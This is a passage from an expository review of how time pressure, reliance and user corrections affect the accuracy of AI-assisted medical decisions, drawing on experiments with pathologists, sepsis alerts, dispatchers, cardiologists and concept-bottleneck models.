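Following a correct recommendation saves time, as Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, point out, so a person in a hurry should sometimes do it. One can put this as a cost weighed against an expected gain. Let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a finding. A user who checks the finding fixes a wrong value with probability d and spoils a correct one with probability w. If one more correct finding is worth B and the time for a check costs c, checking pays when

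[m·d − (1 − m)·w]·B > c.

In an invented example, a model is wrong 10% of the time, and an unhurried user fixes 80% of its errors but makes 2% of its correct values wrong. A hundred checks then produce 8 good corrections and 1.8 bad ones, a net gain of about 6. At ten seconds per check, each net correction takes about 2.7 minutes. If the user has only five seconds per check, and as a result fixes 60% of the errors and makes 5% of the correct values wrong, the net gain drops to 1.5. Each net correction then takes more than five minutes, even though each check takes half as long.

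A full waiting room also raises c, because the user could spend the time on another patient. Since hurry makes checking less productive as well, a user who skips a check may be making a reasonable trade. Skipping it can still be a mistake if she overestimates the model's reliability, or if B is unusually large, as it is for a missed melanoma. For some findings B is zero, as in the earlier skin example, where correcting only the streaks left the patient below the threshold for a referral.

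A similar calculation shows how more reliance can raise average accuracy while leaving more of the model's errors uncaught. As before, q is the model's accuracy on a yes-or-no finding and r is the user's, and their errors are independent. Let s be the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the model's answer. Then

final accuracy = q·r + q(1 − r)·s + (1 − q)·r(1 − s).

Here q·r is the share of cases that the model and the user both get right, q(1 − r)·s is the share where the user switches to the model's correct answer, and (1 − q)·r(1 − s) is the share where she keeps her correct answer when the model is wrong. Raising s changes the total in proportion to q − r, so following the model more often improves average accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than the user. But on the cases the model gets wrong, her accuracy is r(1 − s), which falls as s rises.

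If a model is right 90% of the time, and a user who is right 70% of the time gives way in 30% of disagreements, their joint accuracy is 76% and the user corrects 49% of the model's errors. If time pressure lowers the user's own accuracy to 60% and she gives way in 60% of disagreements, joint accuracy rises to 78%, but she corrects only 24% of the model's errors. A hospital that tracked only joint accuracy would see a slight improvement and miss the fall in corrections.

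### Do hurried people follow the system more?

In the face-matching experiment, the system's help made up for most of the accuracy people lost by having less time. Final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds of viewing and 79.8% after ten. Participants switched between "same" and "different" significantly more often with two seconds (17.7% of trials) than with ten (14.8%).

Much of that increase probably came from more frequent disagreement with the system. Hua and colleagues note that people whose first answers are worse will contradict an accurate system more often, which gives them more chances to switch. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the system was right, participants switched in about 42% of disagreements after ten seconds of viewing and 45% after two seconds. They still switched too rarely, since always accepting the system's answer would have given them a score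 of 92.3%.

The pathologists gave numerical estimates, which allow a finer measure. Rosbach and colleagues compared the first estimate I, the AI's estimate A and the final estimate F:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Reliance is 0 for a pathologist who keeps her first estimate and 1 for one who adopts the AI's. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). When Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on the pathologist's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The change is modest, about as large as the difference in reliance between pathologists one step apart on the study's four-step scale of experience. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

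Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that fits what one already believes. They looked at wrong final estimates where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction, and compared how far the expert's first and final estimates were from the AI's. The slope relating the two distances was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

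This may be the same rise in reliance measured a second time. A pathologist who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate is left with 65% of the original gap, and one who always moves 44% of the way is left with 56%, whether or not the AI agreed with her at first. Rosbach and colleagues recognised that fixed weights could look like confirmation bias, and in a further test they found that experts did give the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own wrong one. They did not repeat that test separately for hurried and unhurried estimates.

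Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using logical rules. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, those under time pressure followed wrong recommendations more when the advice appeared before they had answered. They were also faster with this kind of help than with the others, a pattern not found among participants without time pressure. (A later section covers forced-reflection designs, such as showing the advice only after a first answer.) How much someone over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session predicted how much they did so in the second.

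Luggage screeners did not rely on the aid more when they had 5 seconds instead of 10. This conflicts with earlier experiments, some of them also on luggage, but the accuracy of the aid probably explains much of the difference. The face-recognition system was far more accurate than the people using it. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time and participants working alone 88.3%, so q − r was negative and following the aid could only lower accuracy on average. Accuracy with the aid was indeed lower, at 86.3%. Rieger and colleagues add that the earlier studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid.

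The averages also hide a difference between harmless bags and bags with a threat. The luggage aid raised 8 false alarms and missed only one threat in each block of 60 bags. The reported figures imply that accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% without the aid to 83% with it, while accuracy on bags with a threat stayed at about 90%. Participants seem to have accepted some of the aid's false alarms without benefiting from its 97% detection rate for threats.

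The gastric software helped its users more. In a three-month trial run it had detected 99.6% of slides with cancer, and detecting cancer was where hurried trainees were weak. Song and colleagues report that the group with the software lost less accuracy under the one-hour limit than the group with digital slides alone. The software group's average accuracy was 0.8 to 6 percentage points higher than the other groups', depending on the comparison. With only 12 trainees split into three groups, the differences could partly reflect who ended up in which group.

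### Do more of the system's errors get through?

People who rely more on a system should accept more of its errors. This happened in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles when the advice came first, but the face-matching and pathology experiments found no clear increase in how often people accepted an error. Hua and colleagues found that, on pairs the face-recognition system got wrong, seeing its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The larger drops at the two shorter times fit the expectation, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

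Each participant saw only two system errors per time limit, because the researchers wanted the system to be about as accurate as modern ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. Hua and colleagues also ran an earlier version with easier faces. Its results were in the same direction but not significant, perhaps because people did so well without help.

Whether participants switched to the system's verdict depended much more on their confidence in their first answer than on whether the system was right. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched on 30% of trials when the system was correct and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% in both cases. Participants had little besides their confidence to judge the verdict by, since the photographs had disappeared before it came up. A clinician can usually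 look at the image again if she has time, which gives her a better chance of telling good advice from bad.

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a wrong AI estimate led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Each 280 includes estimates where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where a pathologist who was initially correct saw a wrong AI estimate.

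The errors that got through averaged 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, a shorter report on the same experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) put reliance in these cases at 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. Both comparisons had 19 cases in each condition and the values varied widely, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

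The study also had no second round without AI. Some pathologists would have changed their minds about a borderline sample after two weeks anyway, and those changes were counted as effects of the AI if they matched its error. The same problem affects the 29 cases in which a correct AI estimate replaced a wrong judgement. If every change is attributed to the AI, it made 38 correct judgements about the 25% threshold wrong and corrected 29 wrong ones, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Whether an aid helps can therefore depend on whether it is judged by average error or by the decisions based on the estimates.

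### Do people skip the check?

The luggage experiment came closest to recording a skipped check. Participants saw each full image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, so Rieger and colleagues could record how much they had looked at. With the aid, participants stopped searching harmless bags earlier and uncovered less of them, and one participant never uncovered any part of a harmless bag. Participants given 5 seconds also uncovered less of the harmless bags than those given 10, but the tighter limit did not significantly increase the aid's effect on searching.

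If people weigh the time a search takes against its chance of finding something, stopping early was often sensible. When the aid declared a bag harmless, it was right in 22 of every 23 cases, so searching further would rarely have found anything, but in the remaining case the bag held a gun or a knife. A concept model that is nearly always right when it marks a finding absent gives clinicians the same incentive to stop checking early, even though a finding wrongly marked absent is the error they most need to catch.

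In another experiment, described by Hua and colleagues, people searching medical X-rays with an accurate aid searched less of the image when they had less time. Outside medicine, *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) cites research on judges who were supposed to study the case file and compare their own conclusion with the AI's. When they were short of time, they often followed the AI's recommendation without reviewing the file. Van Voorst adds that hospitals expect AI to save time, which can leave staff less time to check its output.

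### Staged deadlines and concept correction

A countdown on each image doesn't reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic well, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting. A clinician with a long list can hurry through the easy cases and save time for a hard one. Song and colleagues allowed this by setting one time limit for all 100 slides, 34 of which were easy to diagnose at low magnification. Their test was therefore more realistic than one with a limit of ten seconds per image, though it still had no patients, phone calls or consequences. Trials in live care, which the next section covers, have all three but can't control time pressure as precisely.

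The effects of time pressure may also last after the pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with a timer in every other block. The timer changed how people behaved when it first appeared, and their behaviour stayed much the same after it was removed. If clinicians respond similarly, habits from a busy hour could carry over into a quiet one, and experiments that compare the same people with and without a deadline would understate its effect.

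None of the experiments described here tested concept correction under a time limit. Their participants gave one judgement per image and compared it with one answer from the system, whereas the knee model described earlier lists ten concepts. If each concept took ten seconds to check, checking them all would take 100 seconds per knee, so a hurried user would have to choose which to check. In the luggage-screening experiment, most threats appeared in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when a threat was there than when it was elsewhere, while those with 10 seconds did equally well in both places. A hurried clinician may likewise check the concepts that are usually wrong and overlook an error in one that is usually right.

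If a clinician runs out of time, the concepts she has not checked keep the model's values. The record would look the same as if she had checked them and agreed, unless the software logs which concepts she checked.

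## What happened when clinicians could override or correct models in practice?

In hospitals, emergency services and realistic simulations, clinicians have often ignored or overridden models. Sometimes the model was wrong, and sometimes its output came too late or left out something clinicians could see at the bedside. Most of the systems did not let them correct anything before the final answer. The main exception is the software used in a trial with heart ultrasound scans, which let cardiologists redraw an outline that it used to calculate its result.

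*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on live emergency calls in Copenhagen. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians about an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The clinicians were then shown a prototype intended to improve on it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studies AI advice on treating sepsis using the records of past patients, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studies such advice in a simulated ward.

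The heart ultrasound trial is *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023). A newer heart scan study, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), tested software that flags a dangerously narrowed heart valve.

| Study | Setting | What the system showed | What clinicians could change |
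|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Live emergency calls | Alert for suspected cardiac arrest | Nothing in the model; they could follow or ignore the alert |
| Zhang and colleagues, existing alert | Live hospital care | Sepsis risk score and alert | Nothing in the model; they could agree with or dismiss the alert |
| Zhang and colleagues, prototype | Past patients' records | Sepsis forecast and suggested lab tests | Which possible test results to add to the forecast |
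| Sivaraman and colleagues | Past patients' records | Recommended doses of two treatments | Their own decision on each treatment |
| Festor and colleagues | Simulated ward | Recommended doses of two treatments | Their own doses; they could also stop the AI's |
| Playford and colleagues | Stored heart scans | Flag for probable severe valve disease | Their own diagnosis |
| He and colleagues | Stored heart scans | Outline of a heart chamber and the result calculated from it | The outline, which changed the result |

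### Alerts that dispatchers and doctors ignored

An emergency dispatcher must judge by phone whether a patient's heart has stopped. If she thinks it has, she sends an ambulance and a doctor and talks the caller through chest compressions. The Copenhagen software transcribed each call, estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second, and showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen when the estimate passed a threshold. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert had no intermediate finding to check.

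The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software showed the alert for a random half of the flagged calls and hid it for the rest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not, a difference that may be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

The alerts generally came before dispatchers recognised the arrest, by about 20 seconds. But dispatchers who saw the alert took 20 seconds from then to recognise the arrest, hardly less than the 22 seconds taken by those for whom the software had hidden it.

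Distrust is a more likely obstacle, although the trial didn't record why dispatchers acted as they did. They had some reason to be sceptical, because only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of their own suspicions. If dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have caught the 54 arrests they missed, but they would also have sent out 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. A city might accept that increase, which is only 2.7% overall, but dispatchers would still see more than four false alerts for every true one. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needed to raise fewer false alarms.

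The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Its designers planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap they had earlier found between the model and dispatchers. But they compared only arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5% of those, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with a gain of up to about 7 points. Dispatchers may also have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls without them, which would hide some of the benefit. The model also missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because the servers were too small.

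A central complaint about the sepsis alert was that it came too late. The alert is part of Epic, a widely used system for patient records, and calculates a risk score from the data already in the record. Doctors often have to decide about sepsis when a patient arrives, before anyone has entered vital signs or laboratory results. One emergency doctor told Zhang and colleagues that following the tool strictly would put her department three to four hours behind. Sometimes the alert appeared after she had made the diagnosis and started treatment.

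The alert also created work for staff. They had to respond each time it fired, even if only to record that treatment had begun, and if they silenced it, it came back after 15 to 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues give its false-positive rate as 87%, which apparently means that 87% of alerts were wrong. Van Voorst, who held roundtables with 121 doctors and nurses who use algorithms, also describes hospital technology that gives staff extra forms to fill in and false alarms to check.

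All six clinicians had come to ignore the score. The software listed how much each factor contributed to it, but so deep in the menus that only one of them knew. Showing these percentages at the top of the screen would still not have let doctors correct the data or add their own observations. The researchers recruited all six from their own network, so their experience may not be typical, but it shows how lateness, false alarms and extra work can add up until nobody looks at the output.

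### Accepting part of a recommendation

A doctor who gets advice on two treatments can accept one recommendation and reject the other. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 24 intensive-care clinicians decided whether to change patients' intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each made decisions about four past patients, one without AI and three with recommendations from a working model. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done for similar patients, so the override rates are probably higher than they would be in routine use.

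Clinicians made the same choice as the AI on both treatments in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. The researchers also had the clinicians think aloud, which gives a better idea of when the advice mattered. By their count, the advice had no influence on 45 of 72 decisions. Clinicians changed their plans completely to match it in 12 decisions and took only part of it in the other 15.

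Half of the clinicians "negotiated" in this way. One was about to start vasopressors, as the AI recommended, but noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some too. Another agreed with both parts of the advice but wanted to try the fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if they didn't work. Of the other 12 clinicians, seven ignored the AI every time, three either followed it completely or not at all, and two always accepted at least part of its advice.

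The model had ranked combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so a clinician who accepted one recommended dose and changed the other ended up with a combination that the model had ranked lower or never assessed. The software did not check whether the accepted dose should change too, whereas a concept model recalculates its answer after a correction. It is unclear whether negotiating helped or harmed the patients' care, because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis.

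The main obstacle was missing context. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as from raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model had no access to such tests. It sorted each patient into one of 750 states based on vital signs, laboratory values and similar data, and clinicians who thought it had chosen the wrong state had no way to say so. Clinicians rated the model's advice as more useful when a chart showed which measurements had determined the state, but they did not follow it more often.

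A concept such as "likely to respond to fluids" might have helped, because the clinician could have set it after raising the patient's legs and received a new recommendation. But correcting a concept can't change the range of recommendations the developers built into the model. Its fluid doses were so low that one clinician compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her", and its advice came in four-hour blocks, which were too long for some decisions about unstable patients.

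Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype meant to fill in missing information. It forecasts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and lists the five laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. A doctor can click on a test to see how its result might change the forecast. The software updates the forecast once the real result comes in.

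This is similar to concept correction, since a measured value replaces values the software had assumed. But the new value comes from a laboratory, and the doctor can't replace the model's predicted findings with her own judgement. On past patients, the model's area under the curve was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with just the 9.6% that the software selected. As in the knee X-ray experiment, a program supplied correct values from the records. In an emergency department, a doctor would have to order each test and wait.

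The six clinicians tried SepsisLab in sessions of about half an hour and liked it. They said it felt less like a competitor than the old alert did, because it helped them gather evidence and left the diagnosis to them. One warned that it might show too much information at once. Their approval is weak evidence that the tool works, since their complaints had shaped its design and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

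### Would doctors stop dangerous advice?

Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise their own. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

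The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They made two of the six unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement with these safety ratings among doctors who tested the cases beforehand.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a second opinion. It is a fair measure of safety only where a senior colleague is available in time. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors did not stop about 13, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a second opinion either.

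If 5% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would override about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every thousand and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Most overrides would then reject safe advice, so a high override rate would not show that doctors were mainly catching errors. But rejecting a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctors often chose very different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice.

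Doctors may also be influenced by advice that they reject. In the study by Festor and colleagues, doctors changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured this influence much as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists, and found that it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could therefore refuse to let a machine give an extreme dose and still move her own dose towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have caught the change.

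Junior doctors asked for one more often than senior doctors (in 70% of cases, compared with 28%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice. In one of the unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk each doctor out of their decision. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let through advice they had planned to stop.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not spend significantly more time on its explanations or go back to the chart, monitor or patient. They probably recognised an extreme dose as soon as they saw it. A wrongly marked bone spur or blue-white veil would be less obvious, because the user has to look at the image to know that the model is wrong.

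The doctors in this experiment had about seven minutes per patient and no deadline, so lateness and workload were not obstacles. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. The problem was that the doctors also distrusted much of the safe advice. Under the pressure of a real ward, they might also catch fewer of the unsafe doses.

### Correcting a measurement

Playford and colleagues studied software that uses measurements from a heart scan to flag severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Five cardiologists each read 200 scans with and without the software, and could follow or ignore its flags. It flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of 50 moderate ones, and none of the 50 mild or normal ones. The guideline criteria built into the software use the same kinds of measurements that defined the severe cases, which makes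 its perfect score on those cases less surprising.

Even with this help, the cardiologists identified only 83.8% of the severe cases, up from 79.4% (P = 0.073). Most of their errors were in patients with a severely narrowed valve but an unexpectedly small pressure difference across it, and many of these errors remained after the software flagged the case. With the software, they read each scan in 4.5 minutes instead of 6.0.

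Playford and colleagues blame distrust and long-standing habits. More experienced cardiologists seemed less willing to change their minds, but with five readers the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the paper's authors work for Echo IQ, which makes the software, and may be inclined to blame the readers.

In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a literature review, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) conclude that people and AI do better together than either does alone. They did not pool the results of the studies, and neither the valve study nor the Copenhagen trial clearly supports their conclusion. In both, clinicians using the AI still missed cases it had flagged, but in Copenhagen, ignoring the alerts spared ambulance crews many false alarms.

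The trial by He and colleagues comes closest to concept correction. It concerned the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full.

The software estimates the chamber's volumes by tracing its inner wall on the scan and treating the space inside as a stack of discs. A cardiologist who thought the outline was wrong could adjust it, which changed the ejection fraction. Suppose the software estimates 120 millilitres when the chamber is full and 80 after it contracts, for an ejection fraction of 33%. If the cardiologist redraws the second outline and the volume drops to 74, the ejection fraction rises to 38%. That could affect treatment, because doctors consider implanting a defibrillator when the ejection fraction is around 35% or lower.

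Ten cardiologists reviewed 3,495 scans. About half came with an outline by the AI and the rest with one by a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. The cardiologists did not know who had drawn each outline. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the others.

The cardiologists changed the result for 63.2% of scans first outlined by the AI and 69.4% of those first outlined by a sonographer. Most changes were small. The result moved by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the AI-outlined scans and 27.2% of the sonographer-outlined scans, and it crossed the 35% threshold in 1.3% and 3.1%, respectively. The cardiologists could not reliably tell who had drawn the outline, so distrust of AI probably had little effect on these figures.

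Fewer corrections could mean that the AI's outlines were better or that their errors were harder to notice. To help distinguish these, He and colleagues compared the final results with those a cardiologist had reported when the patients were scanned in 2019. The average difference was 6.3 points when the new reading started from the AI's outline and 7.2 points when it started from a sonographer's. This suggests that the AI's outlines were somewhat better, although the 2019 readings weren't necessarily correct.

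The comparison also suggests that frequent corrections may not mean thorough checking. The final results were much closer to the outlines the cardiologists started from (on average, 2.8 points away for the AI's and 3.8 for the sonographers') than to the 2019 readings. He and colleagues see this as anchoring, the tendency to stay near a first estimate. A cardiologist may move an outline in the right direction but stop too soon. Users of a concept model may do the same if they can choose from a range of values, but they can't partly correct a concept that is either present or absent.

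The cardiologists took a median of 54 seconds to review a scan with the AI's outline and 64 with a sonographer's. The AI also saved the two minutes a sonographer typically spent drawing the outline. The review is quick enough for routine work, but these times cover only a single result. On poor-quality images, the cardiologists changed the AI's results about as much as the sonographers' (4.2 and 4.3 points on average), so the AI's advantage seems to disappear on the scans that are hardest to correct.

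Correction was easier in this trial than it would be for most concept models. The ejection fraction follows from the outline by a fixed formula, so a better outline normally gives a better result. In a concept model, a correct finding can still move the prediction away from the right answer, as the scar did in the skin classifier. The cardiologists also had nearly 13 years of practice on average, and they worked on stored scans with no patient waiting for the result.

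Software can now measure many more features of the heart. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a model measured 23 features across 602 scans. The model's measurements differed less from any one human reader's than three human readers' measurements differed from each other. Hospitals could let cardiologists correct all 23 measurements, but many corrections might reflect ordinary disagreement between readers, as with atelectasis on chest X-rays.

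## How much do wrong corrections cost?

Wrong corrections can cancel most of the accuracy gained from right ones, and the more accurate the model already is, the fewer wrong corrections are needed to do this. In a simulated test described below, perfect corrections raised a model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A simulated user who judged 80% of concepts correctly achieved just over half of that gain when allowed to change one concept per case, and only a fifth when allowed to change them all. Accuracy can fall even when every correction is right, because the model may depend on information that a correction erases, or may have learned from faulty labels.

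### The break-even rule

Take a concept that is either present or absent, and let a be the model's accuracy on it. Let d be the chance that a user changes a wrong value and w the chance that she changes a right one. When she has finished, the share of right values is

a′ = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d.

The first term counts the right values she left alone, and the second counts the wrong values she fixed. Accuracy rises only if a′ is greater than a, which means

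(1 − a)d > aw, or d / w > a / (1 − a).

If the model is right 90% of the time, there are nine right values for every wrong one. Corrections then improve accuracy only if d, the share of errors the user fixes, is more than nine times w, the share of right values she changes. A user who fixes 45% of the errors but also changes 5% of the right values leaves accuracy unchanged.

The required ratio is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The hurried user in the earlier example on checking time fixed 60% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct values, a ratio of 12. She would improve a concept that the model gets right 90% of the time but worsen one that it gets right 95% of the time. At 99%, even a user who fixed every error would do net harm if she changed more than about 1% of the correct values. If a hospital installs a better model, the same staff, correcting as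 carefully as before, may therefore make the model's concepts less accurate.

The rule also has a simpler form. Since (1 − a)d is the share of values the user changes correctly and aw the share she changes wrongly, corrections help if more than half of them are right. A clinic could test this by asking a specialist to review a sample of changed concepts, without having to estimate a, d or w. (The next section reports how often people made each kind of change in experiments.)

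A user who replaces every value with her own answer, and is right with probability r, has d = r and w = 1 − r. She helps only if r is greater than a, the same condition derived earlier for disagreements. A user who changes only the values she is sure are wrong can do better. If she fixes half the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct values, she improves any concept on which the model is less than about 96% accurate.

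Average accuracy is a poor guide to where corrections will help, because models can predict some concepts much less accurately than others. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a bird classifier on data with 20% of the concept labels deliberately flipped. It predicted 91.6% of concepts correctly overall, which gives a break-even ratio of about 11. But its accuracy was only 66.5% on the roughly one quarter of concepts most affected by the flipped labels, and 99.0% on the rest, which gives break-even ratios of about 2 and 101. Corrections from a user with a ratio of 10 would raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second.

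### A better concept can still give a worse diagnosis

Corrections that pass the break-even test make the concepts more accurate, but they can still make the diagnosis worse. Two errors sometimes cancel, and fixing only one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. In the invented skin example, the score was −3 + 2N + 1.5V + 0.8S, where N, V and S stand for the atypical network, the veil and the streaks. Suppose a harmless mole has a veil and streaks but no atypical network. With the true values, the predicted risk is 33% and the patient goes home. The encoder wrongly reports a network and misses the veil, which gives 45%, so the patient still goes home. If the user correctly adds the veil but doesn't notice the network error, the predicted risk rises to 79% and the patient gets an unnecessary referral.

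The effect of a mistake also depends on the concept's weight. A wrong entry for the network moves this score by 2, and one for the streaks moves it by 0.8. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that a weighted sum can amplify errors in highly weighted concepts. It proposes a label predictor that compares the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class and picks the closest class. One wrong entry is then less likely to decide the answer, though one right correction presumably has less influence too.

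The break-even rule works for final answers as well as concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the score of every concept labelled as present in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This fixed 41.1% of the model's wrong predictions and spoiled 2.7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 15. Because the model had been right 81.7% of the time, any ratio above about 4.5 would have improved accuracy, which rose to 87.1%. The program still spoiled about three predictions for every ten it fixed, even though it followed the labels.

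### Robots and a fallible corrector

Real medical datasets make it hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the user, the labels or the model. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, whose type depends on a rule the researchers wrote. Round heads, round bodies, antennae, triangular ears and closed mouths each add 6 points towards Glorp, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2.

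The model was given images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which it recognised knees no better than chance. Its seven concepts covered everything in the rule except elbows. A program selected robots for which a correction had a good chance of changing the prediction, and picked the concepts most likely to change it. It then entered answers from a perfect corrector, a simulated expert with 80% accuracy on every concept, or a language model given the picture. An ordinary neural network without concepts scored 88%.

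| Corrector | No correction | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right on 80% of each concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert did best with a single correction and got worse with more, which the break-even rule may explain. The concept that most often needed correcting was the knees. The model was right about them half the time, so the required ratio was 1. An expert who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, so their corrections easily improve accuracy on that concept.

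Even the perfect corrector gained only 0.2 points by correcting more than the first concept, so most of the other values were probably right already. The expert replaced them with her own answers, one in five of which was wrong. Those mistakes also did more harm, since an error about the head moves the score twice as far as one about the knees. If the expert's errors are independent, the chance that all her answers for a robot are right is 80% with one concept, 51% with three and 21% with seven.

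Real users may behave differently from the simulated expert, which answered every question the program asked. A person who is unsure can leave a value alone, or choose "cannot tell" if the screen offers it. The program also prevented many mistakes by asking only about robots whose predicted type seemed easy to change.

Allowing more corrections doesn't always do more harm. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a rule in which only mouth, feet and knees mattered and 87.5% of robots were Glorps. Accuracy was 89.8% when the expert corrected up to one concept, 89.0% with up to three and 90.6% with all of them, probably because mistakes on the other four concepts barely lowered accuracy. But calling every robot a Glorp would have scored 87.5%, and perfect corrections of all concepts reached 97.3%. When one class is rare, as melanoma is among moles, a model with a fallible corrector may be little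 more accurate than one that always predicts the common class.

### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also right on about 80% of concepts, but its corrections helped much less. Across these concepts and a second set described below, the simulated expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect correction, while the language model's produced only 11%. On the true concepts alone, the language model's corrections made the predictions slightly worse.

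The difference came from the correctors' answers about knees. The expert was right 80% of the time and the language model 50%, even though the language model saw a sharper image than the concept model did. To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and left everything else the same. With up to one correction, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.5% for the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% for the expert. On these concepts, swapping their answers about any other single body part changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

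The corrector's accuracy therefore matters most on the concepts the model gets wrong. If a photograph is too blurred for the encoder to identify a finding, a nurse who does well on the other findings may also get that one wrong. A clinic that tests its staff on all concepts together could miss this.

Developers can also remove most of the benefit of corrections without noticing. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues did not allow knees to count against a robot being a Glorp, which in effect set the weight on knees to zero. The model's uncorrected accuracy rose, because it no longer used a concept it could not recognise. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, down from about 8. A developer who chose between the two versions by uncorrected accuracy would pick the one that users can improve less.

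### When every concept has to be right

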